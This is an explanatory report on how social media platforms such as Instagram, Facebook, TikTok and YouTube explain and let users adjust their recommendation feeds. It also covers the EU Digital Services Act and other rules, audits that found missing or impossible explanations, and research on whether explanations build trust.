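Meta has launched its "Your Algorithm" recommendation controls on Facebook (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). The Facebook version also has a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

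Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained why the company had not done this sooner in a June 2026 post, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems represent posts as embeddings, which are coordinates on a map where similar posts lie close together. A photo of the actor Colman Domingo's outfit is near a menswear video by his stylist, and both are near "men's fashion". Software could use these coordinates for years, but nobody could read them. Language models can now describe a cluster of posts in ordinary words.

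This largely solves the problem that Bekavac and Mayer found in X's code, where 145,000 clusters had no stated meaning. But the ranker still uses the coordinates, and a second model supplies the names. Someone has to check separately whether a name fits its cluster and whether the cluster put a given post in the feed.

Instagram describes a list of topics but doesn't mention percentages, which the summary in Red-Rec includes. If three-quarters of the posts in a person's feed are about food, food will presumably come first on the list, but five or six other topics below it could make the feed look varied. The labels on posts don't show the proportions either, because posts that Instagram chose for other reasons have no label.

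Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that people also cannot use the feature to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Mosseri wrote that following used to be a meaningful way to shape one's feed but "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. He said Instagram was working on requests for people, moods and types of content, but he didn't mention viewpoints.

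### What happens to a topic that someone adds

On 10 November 2026, Meta's engineers published an account of how the Your Algorithm controls work on Facebook. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook builds each person's list of interests from what they do in the app. When someone adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period.

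Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts about running score 0.3 for a person who has never shown interest in them, and that posts need 0.5 to appear near the top. If the extra weight doubles the score, running posts reach 0.6 and the person sees them. When the period ends, the score returns to 0.3 unless the person has watched or liked enough running posts to raise the system's predictions. The person's request therefore brings the topic in temporarily, and their behaviour probably decides whether it stays. Someone who adds "foreign news" because they feel they ought to read it, but then scrolls past it, may soon see as little of it as before.

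Extra weight also does nothing for posts that the system never ranks. Facebook gathers only a portion of its public content before ranking. If that portion includes no posts about running, doubling the scores of running posts changes nothing, so a new topic has to influence which posts the system gathers as well as how it ranks them. This matters most for people in a filter bubble, because their past behaviour makes the system least likely to gather posts on the subjects they are missing.

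An older pair of buttons works in a similar way. In its description of Facebook's recommendations, Meta says that "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. But the system also predicts whether a person would press "Show more" on a given post, partly from a list of posts on which they pressed it in the past 180 days. Pressing the button can therefore influence the feed for about six months, even after the direct boost has ended.

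Meta has to predict such requests because it receives so few of them. Meta (2022) explained that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, while the buttons gave engineers fewer data points to learn people's preferences from. The company still valued the buttons because likes are only an indirect sign of what people want.

Topics matter to Facebook's recommendations, but a list of interests can be accurate and still cover only part of what determines the order. Meta lists ten predictions that the system makes about a post. For four of them, it names at least one signal that concerns topics, such as how many posts on a subject the person liked in the past 30 days. The signals for the other six include the length of a video, the person's distance from an event, and whose posts they have saved as screenshots. For posts from friends and followed Pages, Meta says that it uses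 thousands of signals, and it gives fewer details about those that identify problematic content so that people cannot exploit them.

### What other platforms offer

Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people request changes to their feed by writing a post addressed to "Dear Algo." Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of asking for more posts about a basketball game during the live broadcast, or fewer about a television series they haven't caught up on. Each request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That is long enough to avoid spoilers, but a person who wanted a broader feed would have to ask again about twice a week. Dear Algo also starts with the person's request, so it doesn't show them what the system has already inferred about their interests.

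Since 2022, TikTok's "Why this video" panel has given reasons for a recommendation, such as the person's past activity or the video's popularity in their region. A separate page has sliders for broad subjects such as sport and travel. People can easily ask for more of a subject that rarely appears in their feed, since it is already on the page, but the sliders can't show whether the feed has narrowed within a subject.

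YouTube relies more on watch history. Users can delete videos from their history or stop YouTube from recording it. Since 2023, people who have recording off and little or no history have seen an almost empty home page. This shows users how much the page depends on past viewing, but not which topics the page favours as a result.

X has published its ranking code, but the code describes how feeds are ranked in general and doesn't show a user how it ranked theirs. Users can compare the "For You" and "Following" tabs to see what the ranking did to their own feed.

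Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that any user can choose, which allowed researchers to test Pilot and Bonsai there. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces a newer feed, MySky, by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. It lets people look inside their own feed and change it, and anyone with a Bluesky account can try it. Outsiders could not build such a feed on Instagram, where only the company controls the ranking. But people have to seek out MySky, and those who do are probably already curious about how their feed works.

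### How much can users check?

These features are among the many small notices, menus and settings that platforms use to explain themselves. *Behind the Feed* calls these "transparency cues" and counted 210 of them in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. The researchers saved screenshots of each cue and recorded the taps needed to reach it. They classified the cues by design form (where a cue appears and how hard it is to find), information content (what it explains and whether a user can check it) and user agency (what the user can do in response).

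The cues concerned decisions about ranking posts, choosing advertisements, and enforcing platform rules (which the researchers call governance).

| Decision | Cues | Visible without a tap | Linked to a record | Open to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Governance | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

A record here means a history, log or public archive that lets the user look up what happened. Advertising cues lead to records more often, partly because platforms already keep public archives of adverts. Ranking affects nearly everything a person sees, but only eight of the 114 ranking cues led to any record. A user can easily understand a note such as "because you watched similar videos", but can't check it without a list of those videos.

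The 2 per cent figure for challenges matters less for ranking than for deleted posts. People need a way to appeal when a platform deletes their post, but few want to appeal against a recommendation. They are more likely to want to correct their profile, and the researchers counted controls of that kind separately. Even so, only 11 per cent of all cues let people change their preferences, and 55 per cent offered no direct action. Of the cues that did offer an action, 86 per cent gave no information about how far a choice would reach or how long it would last. Someone who presses "see less" on a post about a murder trial may not know whether they have hidden that post, that trial or all crime news.

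How easily users can find an explanation probably matters as much as what it says. Users needed a median of two taps to reach an explanation in a post's menu, four for one in the settings and five for one on a documentation page. The researchers coined the phrase "compliance by displacement" for platforms that technically provide an explanation but put it where few people will see it.

By these standards, Your Algorithm is an improvement. Its labels appear on posts, and the summary is one tap away from Reels. Most of the study's material is probably too old to reflect this, since the EU law it cites was consulted in December 2025, when the feature covered only Reels. But Your Algorithm would still do poorly on records. "From Running" names an interest without listing the posts from which Instagram inferred it, so a user who has never run can delete the topic but can't find out why Instagram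 added it.

The percentages don't measure what users experience, because the researchers counted each cue once, however often people saw it. A label that appears on a billion posts counts the same as a page that nobody opens. Platforms also show different versions of their apps to different people, so the researchers present their counts as snapshots. They did not test whether the explanations were true or whether anyone understood them.

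### A better fit or a wider view?

Companies mostly present these tools as ways to make recommendations suit people better. Instagram said at the launch that Your Algorithm would make recommendations "feel even more tailored to you". Mosseri wrote that people feel uneasy about social media because the experience happens to them rather than being shaped by them, and that giving them more say is in Instagram's business interest. Neither better tailoring nor more say requires a broader feed. A person who loves cooking and asks for more of it gets both, and their feed becomes narrower.

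The same controls can also widen a feed. Take a person whose last 100 posts covered five subjects, and calculate topic diversity with the entropy measure described earlier, using a fixed list of six subjects:

| | Cooking | Football | Music | Travel | Politics | Running | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.79 |
| After asking for more cooking and no politics | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
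| After adding running | 30 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.94 |

These numbers are invented, and only data can show which kind of request people make. Studies of prototypes have had mixed results. Red-Rec suggested unfamiliar subjects and widened what people viewed, while Bonsai's users wrote their own requests and often asked for less of something. Your Algorithm is closer to Bonsai, because its list starts with what the person already likes and they have to think of anything else themselves. If Instagram ended the list with three subjects the person never sees, asking for a wider feed would be as easy as asking for a narrower one.

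The time limit on added topics also favours the existing profile. In the example, posts about running would gradually disappear again unless the person watched them. If they remove politics, they will have few chances to show renewed interest in it, because they no longer see political posts. If removals last longer than additions, a feed could become narrower even when the person adds as many topics as they remove.

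The controls make little difference if hardly anyone uses them. When the feature reached Explore, the trade publication Social Media Today commented that people ask for manual controls but few use them. It also doubted that Meta would hand over so much control if it expected people to change their feeds at scale. This is a journalist's judgement without figures, but it is consistent with Meta's 2022 remark about the shortage of data from its buttons. Most people also ignored the slider in Hsu and colleagues' experiment.

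Meta could settle the question but seems not to have published the numbers. Its reports on ranking changes give views and time spent. Social Media Today lists a 7 per cent rise in views of Facebook posts and videos from ranking improvements in the last quarter of 2025, and a 20 per cent rise in time spent on Threads. In an article on its system cards, the pages that describe each ranking system, Meta mentions research on what people like to read rather than what they learn. The research showed that people want to explore the cards when the information is relevant to them and mixes text with visuals.

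No other large platform appears to have published evidence that its explanations help people recognise a filter bubble. A company could easily gather such evidence by asking people to estimate what they have seen and comparing their answers with the records it already has.

### What EU law requires

The main law on explaining feeds is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. Two of its articles deal directly with recommender systems, meaning any software that suggests content or decides its order.

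Article 27 requires all online platforms except small companies to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The description must explain why the system suggests certain information to people, name the most significant criteria, and give the reasons for their relative importance. It must also mention any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let people switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ordering happens.

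Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not use profiling. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their interests or behaviour. A feed that predicts who will like a cooking video uses profiling, while a list of the most popular videos in a country does not. On the usual reading, a chronological list of posts from accounts the person chose to follow does not use profiling either.

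A platform can comply with Article 27 by publishing one text for all its users. It does not have to show anyone their own interest profile, label individual posts, or reveal what the ranking left out. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish the numerical weights of their ranking criteria.

Article 38 gives people an alternative to the profiled feed, but the profiled feed can remain the default. The alternative also need not be more diverse, and the chronological feeds of Democrats on X were not. It can also be something few people would recognise as a feed. Meta, for example, tells people to use the search box in the Feeds tab to find videos and other content that Facebook has not personalised. Search results depend on the words a person types, so they are of little help to someone who doesn't know what they are missing.

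Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to addressing filter bubbles. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to public debate and media diversity, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. A platform might decide that narrow feeds are such a risk and that a topic summary would reduce it. But the law leaves that judgement mainly to the platform, subject to audits and review by the European Commission.

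### How regulators and courts have enforced it

The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Up to early 2026, its cases under Articles 27 and 38 mainly concerned online shops. It opened proceedings against AliExpress in March 2024, Temu in October 2024 and Shein in February 2026, partly over whether each company had disclosed the main parameters of its recommender system and offered an option without profiling. AliExpress promised improvements, including more transparency about its recommendations, and the Commission made these promises binding in June 2025.

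The European Commission's cases against social networks have mostly concerned other duties. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for the misleading design of X's blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers seeking data. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks from its recommender system, including the move to a system based on Grok. In February, it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommendations along with features such as endless scrolling. An investigation of Meta that began in April 2024 came closer to hidden filtering, since it covered, among other things, whether Meta had been open enough with users about showing them less political content.

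The clearest ruling on a person's right to a different feed came from the Amsterdam District Court. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when people moved to another section or reopened the app. The court ruled that this broke the Act and ordered Meta to make the option directly accessible in the Netherlands and to remember the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

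The dispute was about menus and defaults, which *Behind the Feed* measured by counting taps. A court can fairly easily establish whether an app keeps a user's setting, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a list of "main parameters" is complete, because it would need to know how the ranker works.

### Rules in other countries

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to tell people that they use such algorithms, publish the basic principles behind them, and let people switch personalised recommendations off. The rules go further than the Digital Services Act by also requiring companies to let people select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that are used for recommendations. This is the nearest legal equivalent to the topic controls in Your Algorithm. It is unclear how much this right changes in practice, since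 most of the Chinese app users whom Xie and Qi interviewed did nothing about the repetition they had noticed.

In the United States, senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019. It would have required large platforms to tell people when an algorithm used personal data to select content for them. Platforms would also have had to let people switch easily to a version that used only data they had knowingly provided for that purpose, such as search terms or the accounts they followed. The bill stalled, and so did a later version in 2021.

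American states have since concentrated on children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. DiResta and Kramer note that Meta has also agreed to new features and settings for teenagers under pressure from nearly all the states' attorneys general. These measures are mainly meant to stop personalised feeds from keeping children online for too long. A teenager who gets a chronological feed under such a law will see posts from the accounts they chose, but won't necessarily learn which topics the old feed favoured.

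## Can an explanation of a feed be wrong or give false confidence?

A platform may give the wrong reason for showing a post. Users can rarely check the reason, but researchers sometimes can from outside the platform. They create an account, control everything it does, collect the reasons the platform gives, and compare them with a record of what the account did.

### Reasons that cannot be true

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, applied this method to the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. One of their automated accounts never commented on anything, yet TikTok's explanations for 34 per cent of the videos recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos". Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation, so they didn't distinguish one recommendation from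 another.

The method is better at catching false reasons than at confirming true ones. If the account had left a single comment about cooking, the same explanation for a cooking video would have been possible, and the researchers would have needed an experiment to find out whether the comment had affected the ranking. The 34 per cent is therefore how often TikTok gave one account one impossible reason. The check would have missed any explanation that named something the account had really done but that had no effect on the ranking.

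Wrong explanations matter because people act on them. Suppose someone is told that they see cooking videos because they comment on them. They might stop commenting to see fewer, while TikTok keeps recommending the videos because they watch them to the end. People may also not suspect that an explanation is wrong. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) cites earlier research in which users hesitated to blame the algorithm for errors. Someone who has never commented on a cooking video might assume they had forgotten doing so.

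### Reasons that leave out the important part

Advertisements are easier to audit than posts because researchers can buy them and so know which audience the advertiser chose. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this on Facebook in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They collected 26,173 adverts and their explanations from 35 people who had installed a browser extension. They then ran 135 campaigns of their own aimed at these people, and 96 of the campaigns reached at least one of them.

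The team called an explanation correct if it named only criteria the advertiser had used, and complete if it named all of those that applied to the person. An explanation was misleading if it correctly named one criterion but also gave as a possibility one the advertiser had not used.

Facebook's explanations were never complete when Andreou and colleagues combined targeting criteria. In 79 campaigns, people had to match two or three attributes to see the advert, but Facebook named only one. When two attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, it always named the more common one. For an advert aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. The rarer interest narrows the audience more, so Facebook left out the more informative attribute. In 65 campaigns the team set no location, yet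 Facebook suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people near the user's location. The team did not think this was deliberate.

Castleman and Korolova looked again at Facebook's advert explanations in early 2024, after Meta had begun to let AI choose audiences that advertisers used to specify. They collected 3,868 adverts from 201 people. For 67 per cent of the adverts for local services or events, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. The advertisers may have chosen only those criteria and left software to find people in the right town. If so, the explanations reported the advertisers' choices correctly but left out the more important choice, which the software made. This is the most likely reason for the generic criteria, but the researchers could not tell which adverts had used AI targeting.

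Before Instagram had its topic list, Facebook showed people a similar page of the interests it had inferred about them. Andreou and colleagues found an average of 247 attributes per person, about 4 per cent of which changed each day. Nearly all the reasons Facebook gave for these interests were too vague to check. It might tell someone that they had liked a page related to electronic music without naming the page. When the team created a new account and liked 22 pages about politics and television, Facebook inferred 27 interests, and the team found no sign that its reasons were wrong. However, the interests page left out all the information Facebook had obtained from data brokers, which advertisers could use to choose their audiences.

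*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) proposed a test for such omissions. A page listing a person's interests is opaque if something the person does changes the adverts they see but not the interests listed. Google's page failed this test. After automated browsers visited websites about substance abuse, their adverts changed but the page did not. Passing the test would not prove that a page is complete, because researchers can test only the behaviour they think of.

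### Do the buttons do what people expect?

People can also be wrong about how much control they have. The largest experiment on this is Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), which studied YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. They each installed a browser extension that, for most of them, added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, nothing. The team assigned people to groups at random and counted a later recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video the person had rejected.

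| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla reports that people feel these controls change nothing, and adds that they are right. Its own figures don't support that, since preventing 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations is a substantial effect. The effect may still be hard to notice. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, which describes the experiment in more detail, only about 2.3 per cent of later recommendations in the control group were too similar to a given rejected video. If the percentages in the table held for all recommendations, 23 bad ones in every thousand would fall to about 13 with the channel button and 20 with "Not interested". (The percentages come from pairs of videos that Mozilla had picked out as likely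 to be similar, so this is only a rough guide.)

"Not interested" did far better in an experiment with automated accounts, reported in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023). Each account watched many videos on one topic and then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. But the accounts used the control more persistently than most people would, and against a whole topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as usual. The button may therefore disappoint someone who presses it only once, even if it works with repeated use. The paper also surveyed 300 American users, and 44 per cent of them did not know the button existed.

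The most careful recent test, in Kaplan, Patel and colleagues' *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), used copied TikTok accounts. The researchers recorded what the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then sent the same information from new accounts. TikTok treated these copies as if they had watched the videos themselves. The researchers then had the copies behave differently to see what each action changed. In the first test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16 per cent for those that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not distinguishable from the share in accounts with no history.

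The team then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. Some accounts then stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. The topic increased significantly in 11 of the 15 tests for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in five for accounts that had used the button.

Northeastern University's *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) describes the button's effectiveness as potentially short-lived. The topic returned to accounts that had gone back to watching it in full, so this does not show that requests expire by themselves. Bringing a topic back in response is reasonable for cooking, since people change their minds. But someone who is trying to stop gambling may want the request to hold even if they watch gambling videos in a moment of weakness, and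 TikTok's button does not guarantee that.

Castleman and Korolova tested Facebook's "See less" control, which is supposed to reduce adverts on a chosen topic. They asked some participants to use it for parenting or weight control. Among people assigned to parenting, the share of related adverts fell from 16.3 to 13.9 per cent for those who used it and rose from 13.0 to 19.1 per cent for those who did not. For weight control, the share rose in both groups, but less among those who used it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that "See less" is ineffective. But both differences were in the direction expected if it works, and they collected at most 22 adverts from each person, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

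No published audit seems to have tested Instagram's Your Algorithm, but copied accounts would be a good way to do it. Researchers could give several accounts the same history, delete running from one account's topic list, and compare how many running posts each account received. They should count the posts themselves rather than the "From Running" labels, because Instagram could drop the label and still recommend the posts. They could also watch gambling videos on one account and check whether its recommendations changed without gambling appearing on the list.

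### Why trust is a poor measure of success

People may accept a reason that contains no information. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of others at a university photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the person was in a rush. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone in the queue. For 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. People apparently thought about the reason only when the request would noticeably inconvenience them. Watching one more recommended video takes little effort, so people may also accept an empty explanation of why it was recommended.

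Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The fake slider that Hsu and colleagues tested on a feed had only small effects. Empty explanations probably reassure some people, but nobody has established how many.

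More detail does not always increase trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students in an online course who had graded each other's essays. Software adjusted the grades to correct for lenient and harsh markers. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they saw an explanation of the adjustment. When they also saw the original marks, their trust fell again. Kizilcec concluded that too much information can erode trust, but some students may have found good reason in the marks to doubt the result. The explanation made no difference to trust among students who got the grade they expected. Explanations may also make no difference to trust among people in a filter bubble, because their feed gives them what they expect.

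Detail can also distract people from errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. People who could see how the model calculated its prices were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected the extra information had overloaded the participants.

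Satisfaction with an explanation is an equally poor measure of its accuracy, because a false reason can still be clear. In *Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), 120 people rated explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X on qualities such as clarity, trust and satisfaction. They were generally satisfied, although many doubted that the platforms disclosed everything. Those who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and their knowledge mattered more to the ratings than the platform or style of explanation.

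If an explanation is supposed to help people recognise a filter bubble, those with narrow feeds ought to trust their feeds less as a picture of the world. Suppose half the people in a study have narrow feeds and half have broad ones, and everyone rates the completeness of their feed at 6 out of 10. These invented results compare a faithful explanation with an empty one:

| | Narrow feeds | Broad feeds | Average |
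|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After a faithful explanation | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| After an empty explanation | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A company that looked only at average trust would choose the empty explanation, even though it made people with narrow feeds more mistaken. The faithful explanation would appear to have had no effect. Measuring trust can still be useful, for example because people may ignore an explanation they distrust, but researchers have to compare it with how much trust the feed deserves.

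### Seeing a system and holding it to account

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued more generally against relying on disclosure. They wrote that people who call for transparency often assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and can govern it, and they listed ten ways this fails. Disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it can leave individuals with the work of finding and fixing problems they did not create. A company can also release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Because the system keeps changing, a description may be out of date by the time anyone has understood it.

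Ananny and Crawford, who did not want companies to keep everything secret, argued that people should look across a system as well as inside it, at how code, companies, users and rules together produce a result. For feeds, this means even a perfect list of topics would not change who makes most of the decisions. Someone who learns from Instagram that it shows them mainly football and cooking can change those topics, but they can't make Instagram add viewpoints to the list, prove that the list is accurate, or find out whether millions of other people have the same gap in their feeds.

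One reply is that a partial explanation gives outsiders something to test. Mousavi and colleagues could show that TikTok's reasons were wrong only because TikTok had given reasons they could compare with their account's behaviour. Auditors can also do things individual users can't, such as running hundreds of accounts or publishing a result that a regulator may act on, so users don't have to check each label themselves.

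People outside the platform may also be able to explain a feed. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) describes a method for estimating how strongly a feed responds to a person's past behaviour. The researchers applied it to data from real TikTok users and automated accounts, and they argue that it could generate detailed reasons for recommendations. These reasons would be estimates too, but the platform would not be the only source of information about its ranker.

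This reply depends on repeating audits often. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits and got different results, so a finding about one year's feed may not hold the next. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, recommends continuous audits on several platforms, with automated accounts that behave more like real people. Certifying a topic list as accurate only once would soon be of little use. The audit of Facebook's adverts predates Meta's move to AI targeting, so its detailed findings probably no longer describe what users see.

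### Do published criteria help people game the ranking?

Companies often cite the risk of manipulation as a reason for keeping their ranking criteria secret. That risk is real when they publish exact weights. A document released with Twitter's ranking code in 2023 assigned a weight of 0.5 to a like and 75 to a reply that the post's author then responds to. Readers could see that provoking people into replying and then answering them might raise a post's ranking far more than getting likes.

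But people try to exploit rankings even without such documents. Democracy Reporting International, an organisation based in Berlin, examined TikTok accounts of unclear origin that promoted political parties. Some used popular music and hashtags such as "#fyp", short for "For You page", apparently to reach more people. The people running them did not need a list of TikTok's weights to try this, because anyone can see which videos spread and copy them. Keeping the weights secret may slow manipulation, but it also keeps ordinary users from learning what manipulators have already worked out.

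A personal list of topics is much less useful to manipulators than a list of weights. If Instagram tells one woman that it shows her posts about running, a company selling diet pills learns nothing about how to reach her. Labels on posts reveal slightly more, since the company could try different captions on its own posts to see which ones Instagram files under running. It could then get unwanted posts into the topic, but it can already run much the same experiment by counting views.

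Advertisers could manipulate an explanation. Because Facebook seemed to name only the most common of several similar attributes, Andreou and colleagues warned that an advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that nearly everyone shares, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. The user would then see only the harmless attribute. A platform could prevent this by naming the rarest attribute instead. If it has good reason to keep exact weights from the public, it could still give them to auditors.
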